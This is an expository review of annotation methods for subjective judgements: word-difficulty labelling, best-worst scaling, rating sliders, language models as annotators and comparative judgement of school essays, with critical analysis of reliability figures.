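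The readers were doing complex word identification, which means finding the words in a text that a particular audience may not understand. In "They aimed to ameliorate the situation", software that simplifies text should pick out *ameliorate* and replace it with a simpler word such as *improve*. If it also picks out words that readers already know, it may replace them with ones that don't fit the sentence. Developers train the software on words that people have labelled as difficult or not, but people have never agreed well on those labels.

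### Why the earlier labels were poor

For SemEval 2016 Task 11, a contest between programs that identify difficult words, Paetzold and Specia (2016) asked 400 non-native speakers of English to mark every word they did not understand. Twenty volunteers marked each of 200 sentences, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.244. Krippendorff considers 0.667 the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. The volunteers spoke 45 first languages and ranged from elementary to advanced, so they did not all know the same words. Marks were also rare, with only 6,388 of 232,481 words (under 3%) marked by anyone.

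The contest then made the labels harder to learn from. A word counted as complex in the training data if any of the twenty volunteers had marked it, but only one volunteer had judged each sentence in the test data. The programs therefore learned which words somebody in a group of twenty might not know, but had to predict which words one particular person did not know. Yimam, Štajner and colleagues (2017), in *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Complex Word Identification*, blame the test labels for the contest's poor results. No program scored above 0.36 on the F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program misses difficult words or flags easy ones.

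Yimam and colleagues collected a new dataset, which the organisers of a second contest used in 2018. Workers on Mechanical Turk read paragraphs of five to ten sentences and highlighted up to ten words or phrases. To encourage care, the researchers doubled a worker's pay if at least half of their choices matched those of other workers. According to *A Report on the Complex Word Identification Shared Task 2018* (2018), the researchers also instructed workers to have a certain reader in mind, such as a child or a language learner.

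Even with the bonus, the workers chose very different words. Gooding and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the words were marked by only one worker, and 1.1% by all twenty. The 2018 contest again counted a word as complex if anyone had marked it, so the words with a single mark were labelled complex on one person's judgement. Native and non-native speakers also differed. In the news stories, Yimam and colleagues found that only 15% of the selected words and phrases were chosen by at least one person from each group.

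### Marking against ranking

Gooding and colleagues suspected that the labels were poor because the annotators had little in common and because the yes-or-no format did not suit a property that comes in degrees. They recruited 30 native English speakers aged 21 to 30, all with a graduate degree. Each person worked through 20 sentences from the professionally written news in the dataset by Yimam and colleagues, marking difficult words in ten and ranking words in the other ten. Half of them did the marking first. In both tasks, they judged how difficult the words would be for language learners or people with weak reading skills.

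In the marking task, participants clicked on the words they considered complex and had to choose at least three before they could move on. In the ranking task, the researchers supplied the words and participants entered them into a table from least to most complex.

| | Ranking | Yes-or-no marking |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa, average over all pairs of people | 0.678 | 0.394 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.682 | 0.496 |
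| Average time per sentence | 28.8 s | 38.7 s |

The alpha for ranking is just above Krippendorff's limit of 0.667, and the alpha for marking is well below it. Gooding and colleagues conclude that ranking gives more reliable labels and is probably more efficient.

If these coefficients worked like correlations between annotators, the Spearman-Brown formula could be used to estimate how many people each format needs. Marking would need about twice as many people as ranking to build an equally reliable scale (going by alpha), or about three times as many (going by kappa). With all 30 people, the format would hardly matter, because the formula gives a reliability of at least 0.95 for both. A better format therefore helps most when a project can collect only a few judgements per word.

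### What else differed between the tasks

Participants in the ranking task all judged the same words, but those in the marking task had to search the whole sentence for difficult ones. Between them they marked 62 different words in ten sentences, or about six per sentence. Two people with the same view of a word could still label it differently because one of them overlooked it. The minimum of three words probably added more disagreement, since someone who found only one word difficult had to mark two others and had little reason to pick the same two as everyone else.

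The researchers had also used the earlier workers' marks to pick words that differed in difficulty. They called a word hard if 10 to 20 workers had marked it, medium if 6 to 9 had, and low if 1 to 5 had. They took *politicizing* (14 marks), *warily* (9) and *trip* (2) from one sentence. The participants were therefore ranking words from different parts of a rough scale, which came from the same yes-or-no labels that ranking was meant to improve on. Gooding and colleagues do not report whether the new rankings followed the old counts, which would have been an easy check of validity.

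The two tasks may also have used different sentences. Gooding and colleagues refer to "the 10 sentences" of the marking task, which suggests that everyone marked the same ten and ranked a different ten. With so few sentences, one set could easily have been harder to agree on. Swapping the sets for half the participants would have removed this doubt.

The coefficients are hard to compare because Gooding and colleagues do not explain how they applied kappa to rankings. The kappa of 0.60 for the two readers who swapped the top two of six words counts only identical positions as agreement. It rises to 0.83 if the penalty for a mismatch is proportional to the distance between the two positions, and to 0.94 if the penalty is proportional to the square of that distance.

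For marking, kappa depends on which words it covers. Suppose two readers each mark three words in a 25-word sentence, and they agree on two of them. Kappa over the whole sentence is 0.62, but if it covers only the six words that are plausible candidates, the same marks give 0.33. Gooding and colleagues do not state which words they included. Their kappa and alpha for marking also differ by 0.10, although the two measures are usually close on the same yes-or-no labels.

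The times have similar problems. Participants who ranked words did not have to find them first, and the reported time excludes the work of choosing the words, including the marking by twenty earlier workers that the choice depended on. However, participants had to re-enter each word in a table, which is probably slower than clicking on it, so a better interface might have made ranking faster still.

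Gooding and colleagues concede most of this about speed. They write that the shorter time is partly expected because the words were chosen in advance, and that they did not control for the two interfaces or count the earlier annotation. They also leave the effect of their uniform group of participants to later research. But they are less cautious about agreement, although choosing the words in advance could have raised it as easily as it reduced the time.

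They also suggest that rankings can be extended to a full dataset without further labelling. This would need more than the rankings they collected, because participants ranked words only against others in the same sentence, and no chain of comparisons connects one sentence to another. The hardest word in one sentence might be easier than the easiest in another. Yes-or-no marks partly avoid this problem, because the share of people who mark a word has roughly the same meaning in every sentence.

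### Ranking words that are nearly alike

In an earlier task, asking people to rank closely matched words did not produce better agreement than yes-or-no marking. In *SemEval-2012 Task 1*, Specia, Jauhar and Mihalcea (2012) gave annotators a sentence with a gap and several words that could fill it, and asked them to rank those words from simplest to most complex. For *bright*, the candidates might be *clear*, *light*, *luminous* and *well-lit*. Kappa was 0.386 for the four people who ranked a trial set and 0.398 for the five who ranked a test set, about the same as for yes-or-no marking in 2019.

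Specia and colleagues found that annotators often agreed on which words belonged to a simpler group and which to a harder one, but not on the order within each group. The words in the 2019 ranking task came from different groups by design.

A little arithmetic shows how strongly spacing can affect the result. Suppose that two annotators judge a pair of words independently, and that each puts the harder word on top with probability p. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

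observed agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Specia and colleagues counted two annotators as agreeing if they put a pair in the same order. If there are no ties, chance agreement is one half, and kappa simplifies to

κ = (2p − 1)²

For two words that are far apart, p might be 0.95, which gives a kappa of 0.81. For two near-synonyms, p might be 0.6, and kappa drops to 0.04, even with the same format and annotators. A kappa of 0.398 corresponds to a p of 0.82, and a kappa of 0.678 to a p of 0.91. On Thurstone's scale, the distance between the words has to grow by only about half to raise kappa from the first value to the second. This calculation is only an illustration, because it treats all pairs as equally far apart and assumes that both studies calculated kappa in the same way. But the words in a set with 14, 9 and 2 marks could plausibly be 1.5 times as far apart as those in a set of synonyms.

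Gooding and colleagues point out that the 2012 annotators ranked synonyms of roughly equal complexity, while their own participants ranked words of different complexity. Yet they suggest that their kappa is higher than the 2012 one because their participants had more in common.

A shared background probably did help. In 2012, the two annotators who agreed best, with a kappa of 0.52, had the same first language and education and very similar levels of English. But this was the best result among several pairs, so it exaggerates the benefit of a shared background, and it is still well below 0.678.

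The 2012 rankings were still usable despite low agreement between individuals. Specia and colleagues averaged them, then tested a simple rule that ranked the words by how often they appear on the web. On the test set, the rule's kappa with the averaged ranking was 0.471, higher than the average agreement between two annotators. Averaging evidently cancelled out some of the individual disagreement.

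The spacing of items in difficulty also affects a later study of Swedish. In *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions*, Alfter, Lindström Tiedemann and Volodina (2022) used best-worst scaling to order 180 expressions by difficulty. The rankings by learners, teachers and specialists in language levels correlated very highly, and the researchers conclude that professional knowledge does not influence comparative judgements. But they took equal numbers of expressions from coursebooks at five levels, from beginner to advanced. Learners and teachers could agree on the order of the levels and still disagree about expressions within a level, where professional knowledge would matter most.

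### Rating words instead

The largest later dataset, CompLex 2.0, used ratings instead of rankings or yes-or-no labels. Shardlow, Evans and Zampieri (2021) present it in *Predicting Lexical Complexity in English Texts*. People rated 9,000 single words and 1,800 two-word phrases from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). Each item appeared in a sentence from the Bible, the European Parliament or a biomedical article, and had about 26 ratings on average. The researchers cite the finding that comparisons are more consistent, but chose ratings because they wanted to know how difficult a word is in its own sentence, not relative to another word.

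They also object to using the share of yes answers as a scale. A word that half of the annotators mark may be very easy for one half and unknown to the other, rather than moderately difficult for everyone. An average rating has the same weakness, since a 3 can come from people who all chose 3 or from a mixture of 1s and 5s, but the individual ratings at least show which happened.

Shardlow and colleagues conclude from indirect evidence that rating is better than binary labelling for this purpose. They trained models to predict the labels from properties of the words, such as length, and checked which groups of properties helped. A good set of labels should depend on properties known to make words difficult. Five groups helped with the 2016 labels, none with the 2018 labels and three with the ratings of single words in CompLex. Many more helped with the two-word phrases, but the 2016 data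 had no phrases. For single words, then, ratings did better on this test than the 2018 labels but not better than the 2016 labels.

The datasets also differ in their texts, their annotators and the question the annotators answered. When the researchers converted all the labels to five categories, their models predicted the older labels more accurately than the new ones. They acknowledge that they compared a subjective set of binary labels with a more objective set of ratings, and that binary labels with clearer instructions might have done better. Nobody judged the same words in both formats, so CompLex does not show whether rating is better than binary labelling.

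One rating took 21.6 seconds on average, because the worker had to read a whole sentence to judge one word. Participants in the 2019 study spent 28.8 seconds on a sentence in which they ranked several words. The two groups worked under different conditions, but asking about several words per sentence clearly spreads the reading time over more judgements, whatever the format.

### When disagreement is the information

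Gooding and Tragut (2022), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, argue that much of the disagreement between annotators is real, because a word can be hard for one reader and easy for another. The studies described so far treated it as a fault in the labels. They think that offering annotators bonuses for matching each other, or telling them to imagine a different reader, makes the labels less valid because it changes what annotators are trying to do. Participants in the 2019 study were told to imagine a different reader, so their rankings show what well-educated native speakers think learners find hard, which may differ from what learners do find hard.

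Gooding and Tragut instead built a separate model for each of 1,225 readers, most of whom had learned English as a second language. The software showed a reader one word at a time, and the reader said whether they could confidently define it. After each answer, the software gave the same label to the 150 most similar words, retrained the reader's model and showed the word whose label the model now predicted with the least confidence. It stopped after 23 answers, and the reader then judged 22 more words as a test. Yes-or-no answers suit this purpose better than rankings would, because the software has to find each reader's threshold.

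The personal models reached an F-score of 0.751 on the test words, compared with 0.669 for a rule that flagged every word more than 10% of the group found difficult. The gain was largest for beginners (0.763 against 0.608), but there were only eight of them. Intermediate learners also gained (0.720 against 0.624), while self-described native speakers gained almost nothing (0.761 against 0.754). A cut-off other than 10% might have narrowed the gap. Readers only reported whether they knew each word, and Gooding and Tragut note that learners sometimes think they know words they cannot define.

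### Labels since 2025

Agreement is still moderate when people mark difficult terms in running text. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes a dataset in which two of the paper's authors marked expert terms in 400 medical abstracts. Their agreement, measured as an F-score, was 0.52. Many of the disagreements were about where a term began or ended. Annotators can't disagree about this when the terms have already been picked out, which is another reason to separate finding difficult words from judging how difficult they are.

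Language models now do some of the labelling. In *CEFR-Annotated WordNet*, Kikuchi, Ono and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assign difficulty levels to 10,644 word meanings in WordNet, a large English dictionary database. The model compared WordNet's definitions with those in a learners' vocabulary list that already had levels, and rated their similarity from 1 to 7 rather than judging difficulty itself. If the rating was 1 or 2, the researchers copied the level from the list to the WordNet meaning.

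Kikuchi and colleagues used a seven-point scale because they considered a choice between "same" and "different" too restrictive. They still had to pick a cut-off, and a stricter one would have left more meanings without a level, while a looser one would have let in more false matches. With the scale, they could choose the cut-off after seeing the ratings, which yes-or-no answers would not have allowed. They did not check a sample of the labels by hand, but they trained one model on the new labels and another on the original list, and both predicted the list's levels about equally well.

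Models can also rate words and phrases directly. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) tests this on metaphors, a related problem, and reports that three GPT models, given the instructions originally written for people, produced ratings that correlated highly with human ones. The models' ratings of metaphor familiarity also predicted people's response times and brain activity about as well as human ratings did. Such outside measures would be valuable for word difficulty too, because a model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. A single rating from a model, like an average over people, also leaves out the differences between readers that Gooding and Tragut wanted to capture.

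### An experiment that would separate format from word selection

To find out how much ranking itself contributes, researchers could choose a few words in each of 40 sentences using the old counts. In half of the sentences, the words would be far apart, with counts such as 14, 9 and 2. In the other half they would be close, with counts such as 9, 8 and 7. Four groups of similar readers would then work on all 40 sentences:

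| Group | Task |
|---|---|
| Search and mark | Find the difficult words in the whole sentence, with no minimum |
| Mark | Say yes or no to each chosen word |
| Rate | Score each chosen word from 1 to 5 |
| Rank | Put the chosen words in order |

Comparing the two marking groups would show how much disagreement comes from the search. Comparing marking with ranking on the same words would show the effect of the format, and comparing the two kinds of sentence would show whether that effect depends on spacing.

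The groups' kappas would still not be comparable, so the researchers should build a scale from each group's answers and test each scale against a measure from outside the experiment, such as the share of language learners who can correctly define each word. Each scale should use the same total working time, including time spent choosing words. To compare words across sentences, the ranking group would also need some sets that mix words from different sentences.

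If comparison itself helps, the ranking scale should match the learners' results more closely than the marking scale does for both kinds of sentence. If the 2019 result came mainly from the choice of words, ranking's advantage should shrink or disappear once the marking group judges the same words.

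## Scoring the sentiment of words by picking the best and worst of four

Unlike the studies of word difficulty, a 2017 experiment by Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared two formats on the same items. Crowd workers judged the sentiment of 3,207 English words and phrases (how positive or negative they are) both by rating them and by best-worst scaling, in which the annotator picks only the most positive and most negative of a few items. Best-worst scaling gave more reliable scores, by a wide margin for phrases such as *nothing wrong*. But the researchers collected the same number of judgements in each format, and one best-worst judgement takes more work than one rating.

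### How best-worst scaling works

Jordan Louviere, who studied consumer choice, developed the method in 1991. Annotators usually see four items at a time. For example, if a worker sees *superb*, *good*, *okay* and *awful*, and picks *superb* as the most positive and *awful* as the most negative, then *superb* ranks above the other three and *awful* ranks below *good* and *okay*. These two choices order five of the six pairs, all except *good* and *okay*.

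In larger sets, choosing the best and worst items gives the order of a smaller share of the pairs, such as 9 of 15 with six items and 13 of 28 with eight. Even so, *Taboo language across the globe*, a multi-lab study of offensive words, cites research that found six items to be the best compromise between quality and efficiency.

Choosing the best and worst of four words has 12 possible answers, so one answer can hold about 3.6 bits, compared with 3.2 for a rating on a nine-point scale. Like a single pairwise comparison, a best-worst judgement is easier to make than a rating, but it can hold at least as much information as the rating.

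To turn the answers into scores, researchers usually just count:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

If workers see a term 80 times and pick it as the most positive 40 times and the most negative 4 times, it scores (40 − 4) / 80 = 0.45. Scores run from −1 to 1. A score of 0 can mean that workers never picked the term, or that they picked it as the most positive and the most negative equally often.

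Counting does not adjust for how strong the other items in a set were. *Good* will probably come first in a set with *okay*, *table* and *sad*, and last in a set with *superb*, *wonderful* and *excellent*. The second result is weak evidence against *good*, but it cancels out the first. A model such as Bradley-Terry or TrueSkill would allow for the stronger competition. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used counting because earlier research had found that it and more elaborate models give similar results.

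### The same terms in both formats

About half of the 3,207 terms were single words. The rest were short phrases combining these words with a negator (*not*, *never*), a modal verb (*might*, *should*) or an adverb of degree (*very*, *fairly*). In the rating task, twenty workers scored each term from −4 to 4, and the researchers averaged the scores. For best-worst scaling, they drew 6,414 random sets of four terms, so that each term appeared in eight sets, and ten workers judged each set. Each format therefore used 64,140 judgements, or 20 per term.

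The researchers measured split-half reliability, the correlation between scales built from two random halves of the judgements. It was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with three judgements per term in each half, 30% of the ten that ratings needed. The difference was small for single words and much larger for some phrases:

| Terms | Number | Best-worst | Ratings |
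|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| All phrases | 1,586 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Phrases with a modal verb | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negator | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negator | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Mohammad has since scored a list of more than 20,000 words and phrases, mainly using best-worst scaling. *Ousiometrics* (2026), which analyses that list, also reports that its scores have better split-half reliability than those from studies that used rating scales.

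The best-worst figures in the 2017 experiment are probably too high, though, and the same problem may affect the SorTable trial. Kiritchenko and Mohammad split the ten answers to each set between the two halves, so the chance effects of which terms were grouped together influenced both halves in the same way. Ratings of single terms do not depend on how terms are grouped.

A simple case shows how large the effect could be. If all workers agreed perfectly on the order of the terms, split-half reliability would be 1, however the sets were composed. A term that is more positive than a share u of the others would come first in a random set of four with probability u³ and last with probability (1 − u)³. These probabilities imply that real differences between terms contribute 0.271 to the variance of the scores, and the chance makeup of each term's eight sets contributes 0.029. If the researchers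 drew new sets, the new scores would therefore correlate with the old ones at only about 0.90 (0.271 / 0.300).

This is only an illustration, since real workers disagree, but it fits another result. The finished best-worst and rating scales correlated at 0.93, lower than expected for two such reliable measures of the same thing. The random draw of the sets of four could explain much of the shortfall.

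### Phrases such as *nothing wrong*

Workers' ratings of positive phrases with a negator varied more than usual, perhaps because a phrase such as *nothing wrong* denies something bad without praising anything. One worker might treat it as neutral and another as clearly positive. When such a phrase appears beside three other terms, the worker only has to decide whether any of the others is more positive or more negative.

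The two formats ranked these 83 phrases in unrelated orders, with a correlation of −0.05. The low reliability of the ratings would weaken any correlation, but if both formats measured the same thing, the correlation should still have been around 0.5, given the reliabilities of the two scales. The formats may therefore have measured somewhat different things, and reliability cannot show which came closer to the sentiment readers perceive.

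Kiritchenko and Mohammad also asked workers to rate 180 terms again, after a few minutes to a few days. The second rating differed from the first 37% of the time, and those differences averaged 1.27 points. They did not repeat the best-worst task in the same way, so these results show that ratings are unstable but not that best-worst choices are more stable.

*Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* (Burton, Burton and colleagues, 2019) compared best-worst scaling with ratings, using photographs of faces. People judged how distinctive 30 faces looked, either by rating them from 1 to 9 or by picking the most and least distinctive of five, and repeated the task at least three days later. The average correlation between a person's two sets of scores was 0.66 with best-worst scaling and 0.53 with ratings. The faces appeared in new sets each time, so seeing a face with the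 same others twice cannot explain the advantage of best-worst scaling. In a second experiment, on trustworthiness, the average correlations were 0.76 with best-worst scaling and 0.63 with ratings.

Burton and colleagues also tested validity by asking people to order faces by attractiveness, three at a time. In all six sets of three, best-worst scores predicted a person's orders better than that person's ratings did. The researchers note that ordering faces is more like best-worst scaling than like rating, which may have favoured the best-worst scores. *Specificity ratings for Italian data* cites similar evidence that best-worst scores for words had higher predictive validity than ratings or numerical estimates.

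### Equal judgements and equal work

A worker makes one choice about one term when rating, but reads four terms and makes two choices for a best-worst judgement. With 20 judgements per term in each format, workers read each term 20 times for rating and 80 times for best-worst scaling. In the faces experiment, the two tasks also had equal numbers of trials, but people saw each face once in the rating task and five or six times in the best-worst task.

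The Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough estimate of how reliable the ratings would be if people read each term as often as in best-worst scaling. With four times as many ratings, the split-half reliability for all terms would rise from 0.95 to about 0.99, level with best-worst scaling. For positive phrases with a negator, it would rise from 0.17 to only 0.45, still far below the 0.79 for best-worst scaling. The advantage of best-worst scaling for ordinary words therefore depends on how one counts the work, but its advantage for these phrases is too large to be explained that way.

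The 2017 study did not compare how long the two methods take, which matters to most project teams. Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many judgements to reach 0.95, so it saves time only if one judgement takes less than 3.3 times as long as one rating.

*The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* (Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) gives one estimate of how long each kind of judgement takes. Four linguists looked for bias in messages in which employees praised their colleagues. They reported spending 25 seconds assigning a sentence to categories of bias and 60 seconds picking the most and least biased of four sentences, which is 2.4 times as long. This ratio may not apply to rating the sentiment of words, because the linguists assigned categories instead of ratings and read sentences instead of words. If it did apply, best-worst scaling would reach a reliability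 of 0.95 in about 72% of the time that ratings take.

Later papers quote a different figure from this study, that best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long. That figure compares the total time for 107 sentences, about three and a half hours against 45 minutes. Those hours imply about two sets per sentence, so each linguist saw every sentence about eight times in the best-worst task and once in the other. The figure does not measure how long each format takes to reach the same reliability.

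Glenn and colleagues also found that best-worst scores correlated at 0.72 with the share of the four linguists who marked any bias in a sentence. They conclude that simple labels can provide much of the same information, as long as researchers keep each annotator's answer instead of a majority vote.

Best-worst scaling is also wasteful when the property is rare. In a larger collection from the same company, only 452 of 4,224 sentences showed bias. At that rate, nearly two thirds of random sets of four would contain no biased sentence, yet annotators would still have to pick the most and least biased. Glenn and colleagues avoided most of this waste by labelling the sentences first and using only those marked.

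Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, compared best-worst scaling with ranking a whole list. People judged the importance of ten life values, such as tradition and achievement, twice within a few minutes. Their two orders were more alike when they used best-worst scaling, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.69, compared with 0.47 for ranking. When people ranked the list, the value in sixth place changed 81% of the time and the value in first place 54%, so asking only about extremes avoids the least stable decisions.

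However, the best-worst sessions took 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 4.6 for the ranking sessions. Each value appeared six times in the best-worst task and once in the ranking. Liang and colleagues consider the extra reliability worth the time, but they did not test whether averaging two rankings from each person would have been as reliable.

### Scoring several items side by side

Comparisons alone cannot give absolute scores, so *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (Sakaguchi and Van Durme, 2018) combines comparison with direct scoring. In its method, EASL, annotators see five items together and score each one on a continuous scale.

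The software describes what it knows about each item by a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, which both start at 1. When an annotator gives the score s, converted to a number between 0 and 1, the update is

new α = α + s and new β = β + (1 − s)

The item's estimated value is the peak of the curve, (α − 1) / (α + β − 2). After scores of 0.8 and 0.6, α is 2.4 and β is 1.6, so the estimate is 1.4 / 2, or 0.7, which is the average of the two scores. Any advantage over ordinary ratings must therefore come from seeing the items together and the choice of items. The software picks the items with the most uncertain values and usually groups them with others that seem similar.

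In the first test, workers judged how common 150 verbs are, and two rounds of EASL matched the true frequencies about as well as three ordinary scores per verb. In the second, they placed 150 political statements between very conservative and very liberal, and four rounds did about as well as six ordinary scores. Sakaguchi and Van Durme call this a 50% gain in efficiency, since the same budget would cover 50% more items in the first test. But they set payments assuming that every item takes five seconds and do not report actual times, so the gain is again in the number of judgements.

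They also reduced the same side-by-side answers to pairwise results and built a scale from those alone, which ordered the statements well but compressed their scores towards the middle. A statement with a reference value of 0, the conservative end, scored 29.9 from comparisons alone and 7.4 with EASL. One with a reference value of 100 scored 75.8 and 91.9 respectively. Stretching the scale would not solve the problem in general, since it would push some statements to the conservative end even if all of them were liberal. However, the reference values were average ratings, so this test favoured methods that use direct scores.

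*Goldilocks* (Chen, Weld and Zhang, 2021) builds comparison into the rating scale. An annotator places each item on a slider that already shows other items at their agreed positions. They move one handle up from the bottom until the next example no longer seems clearly lower than the new item, then move another down from the top until the next example no longer seems clearly higher. The two handles mark a range instead of a point. If the ranges of two items overlap, the annotator cannot tell them apart.

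In a separate test, raters gave single positions instead of ranges. Marking the scale with examples instead of written descriptions reduced disagreement about how offensive online comments were and how filling a meal looked. But when raters judged the age of people in photographs, replacing the numbers on the scale with example photographs raised disagreement by about 60%, because people already share an understanding of what 40 years means. Examples help most when a scale has no familiar units.

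The ranges also separated an annotator's uncertainty about where to place an item from disagreement between annotators, which ratings mix together. Uncertainty shows up as a wide range and disagreement as scattered ratings. In Chen and colleagues' data, the two were almost unrelated.

Chen and colleagues did record the time. These are the medians for one worker and ten items, including training:

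| Task | Online comments | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per item | 238 s | 308 s |
| All 45 pairwise comparisons | 502 s | 514 s |
| One range per item | 593 s | 430 s |

Collecting a range took longer than collecting a rating, but 20% to 48% less time than collecting both ratings and comparisons. The table also shows that the number of judgements can be a misleading guide to the time they take. A comparison took about 11 seconds and a rating 24 to 31 seconds, so 45 comparisons took only about twice as long as ten ratings.

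### Best-worst scaling as the standard for cheaper methods

In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) accept that best-worst scaling gives good scores and ask which cheaper method comes closest to it. To get a standard for comparison, they sorted Amazon product reviews by repeated best-worst judgements. A worker picks the most positive and most negative of four reviews. Those two stay on the screen while two new reviews replace the others, and the worker chooses again. The answers divide the collection into high, middle and low groups. Repeating the process within each group gives nine groups, and a third round gives 27.

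The researchers then compared several direct methods on 100 reviews, with ten judgements of each review per method. A slider and a seven-point scale performed best. Both had an intraclass correlation of 0.74 for a single worker, and the average scores from both correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' star ratings. The slider was the fastest method and, with only one judgement per review, came closest to the best-worst order. Han and colleagues conclude that researchers can "comfortably rely" on direct scores for large collections.

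For product reviews, the match with the reviewers' own star ratings supports this, since those ratings did not come from best-worst scaling. The best-worst standard is less reliable, because only one worker made each judgement and a review put in the wrong group in the first round can't be moved to the right one later. Han and colleagues also timed only the direct methods, and for best-worst scaling they used Glenn and colleagues' figure of 4.5.

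The slider worked less well when Han and colleagues used it to score replies in conversations, many of them written by chatbots. Different workers' scores correlated at only about 0.3. The researchers did not collect best-worst judgements of those replies, so it is unclear whether a comparative format would have done better or the replies are just hard to judge.

### Best-worst labels from a language model

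Language models can now make these choices. Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024), in *You are an expert annotator*, had GPT-3.5 judge how strongly tweets expressed joy, anger, fear or sadness. With best-worst scaling, the model's scores correlated at 0.78 with scores from people. When it rated one tweet at a time, the best version of the rating scale reached 0.62.

The model's ratings depended heavily on the design of the scale. The correlation was only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 without descriptions. When the model rated four tweets in the same prompt, the correlation was 0.64 on that scale and 0.66 on the best one. The model, too, got part of the benefit of comparison from seeing several items together, even though it still gave each one a score.

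The test was unequal in two ways. The model judged each tweet eight times in best-worst scaling but rated it only once. The human scores also came from best-worst scaling, using the same sets of four. To check whether the source of the human scores mattered, Bagdon and colleagues used news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100 for six emotions. Best-worst scaling came closer to the human scores for three emotions, and rating headlines in groups of four came closer for the other three. When each prompt covered all six emotions, as in the original task, ratings did better for five of the six. A model appears to match human labels best when it uses the format that produced them.

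Bagdon and colleagues recommend best-worst scaling for new collections, partly because people usually collect labels to train another model. A small model trained on the best-worst labels for the tweets predicted human scores with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.66 for one trained on single ratings and 0.78 for one trained on the human labels. But the human scores in this test were again best-worst scores. The choice of labelling model also mattered as much as the format. With the same best-worst sets, labels from the older GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.65 with human scores, and those from Meta's Llama 2 had 0.52. GPT-3.5 is far behind the models of 2026, which may need less help from comparison. To test this, researchers would need to check the newer models' labels against a measure that came from neither format, such as the writers' own reports of how they felt.

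## Marking school essays by comparison

Schools have used comparison on a larger scale than any of the projects described so far. Teachers read pairs of pupils' scripts on a screen and pick the better of each pair. Software then turns their choices into scores, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. No More Marking, the largest provider, reports in *Rapid, Reliable Essay Marking with AI-Enhanced Comparative Judgement* that over 1,400 schools worldwide use it.

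Early supporters of comparative judgement reported reliabilities above 0.9, but the way their software chose the pairs inflated those figures. Later research suggests that marks can work about as well as comparisons if more than one examiner marks each script.

### How adaptive pairing works

Alastair Pollitt, who worked at the exam board Cambridge Assessment, proposed replacing marking with comparison. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early trial at Goldsmiths, University of London, in which six judges sat around a table and compared 20 paper portfolios. They often had to wait for a portfolio that someone else was reading, and the pile soon got mixed up. Their ranking still correlated at 0.89 with an earlier one, so the team moved the work online.

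In the main trial, reported in 2009, 28 judges compared about 350 design and technology portfolios. They made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. To get more information from each comparison, the software used adaptive pairing, which matches items of similar estimated quality. Comparing a very good portfolio with a very poor one adds little because the result is usually predictable. If p is the probability that one of the two is judged better, the information in the result is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is highest when the chances are even.

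The software chose the pairs in three stages:

1. In the first round, it paired portfolios at random.
2. In the next three rounds, it paired portfolios that had the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament.
3. After that, it estimated every portfolio's score after each round and paired portfolios whose scores were about 0.67 apart. The odds that the stronger one would win were then about 2 to 1, and the result held about 90% of the maximum information.

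The final scale had a reported reliability of 0.95. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) later reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays compared by 23 judges.

### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

These figures are values of scale separation reliability (SSR), the share of the variance in the estimated scores that is not estimation error:

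SSR = (variance of the estimated scores − average squared error) / variance of the estimated scores

In the 2009 trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical error of about 0.67. Squaring these gives variances of about 9 and 0.45, so the reliability was about (9 − 0.45) / 9, or 0.95.

Nobody knows the true scores, so the software has to estimate both the spread and the error from the same comparisons. Adaptive pairing distorts those estimates. Suppose that 100 essays are equally good, so that every comparison is a coin toss. After one random round, 50 essays have a win and 50 have a loss, purely by chance. What happens over the next nine rounds depends on the pairing:

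- **Random pairing:** The lucky and unlucky essays keep meeting, and each group wins about half of these later comparisons. By the end, the lucky group has won about 164 of its 277 comparisons with the unlucky group, or 59%. The model estimates a gap of only about 0.37 between the groups, and more rounds would shrink it further.
- **Strictly adaptive pairing:** Lucky essays meet only other lucky essays. They win about half of these comparisons, but the model treats that as an even record against strong opponents, so their scores stay high. Against the unlucky group, their record remains 50 wins out of 50, because the two groups never meet again.

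Real systems are less strict, since an essay that loses falls in score and is then compared with essays that are rising. But essays with very different scores are rarely compared, so early mistakes can remain. The calculated error in the scores still stays small, because pairs with similar scores give the model the most information. A large spread of scores and a small error give an SSR close to 1.

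In *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, Hamilton and Tawn (2024) show that the model produces the same scores from the same results, regardless of how the software chose the pairs. The bias arises because adaptive pairing makes extreme sets of results more likely.

Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment demonstrated the problem with simulations in 2015. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports that adaptive pairing can produce a scale separation reliability (SSR) above 0.8 from random judgements, when the true reliability is zero. Chris Wheadon founded No More Marking, so the criticism did not come only from an exam board that relied on marks.

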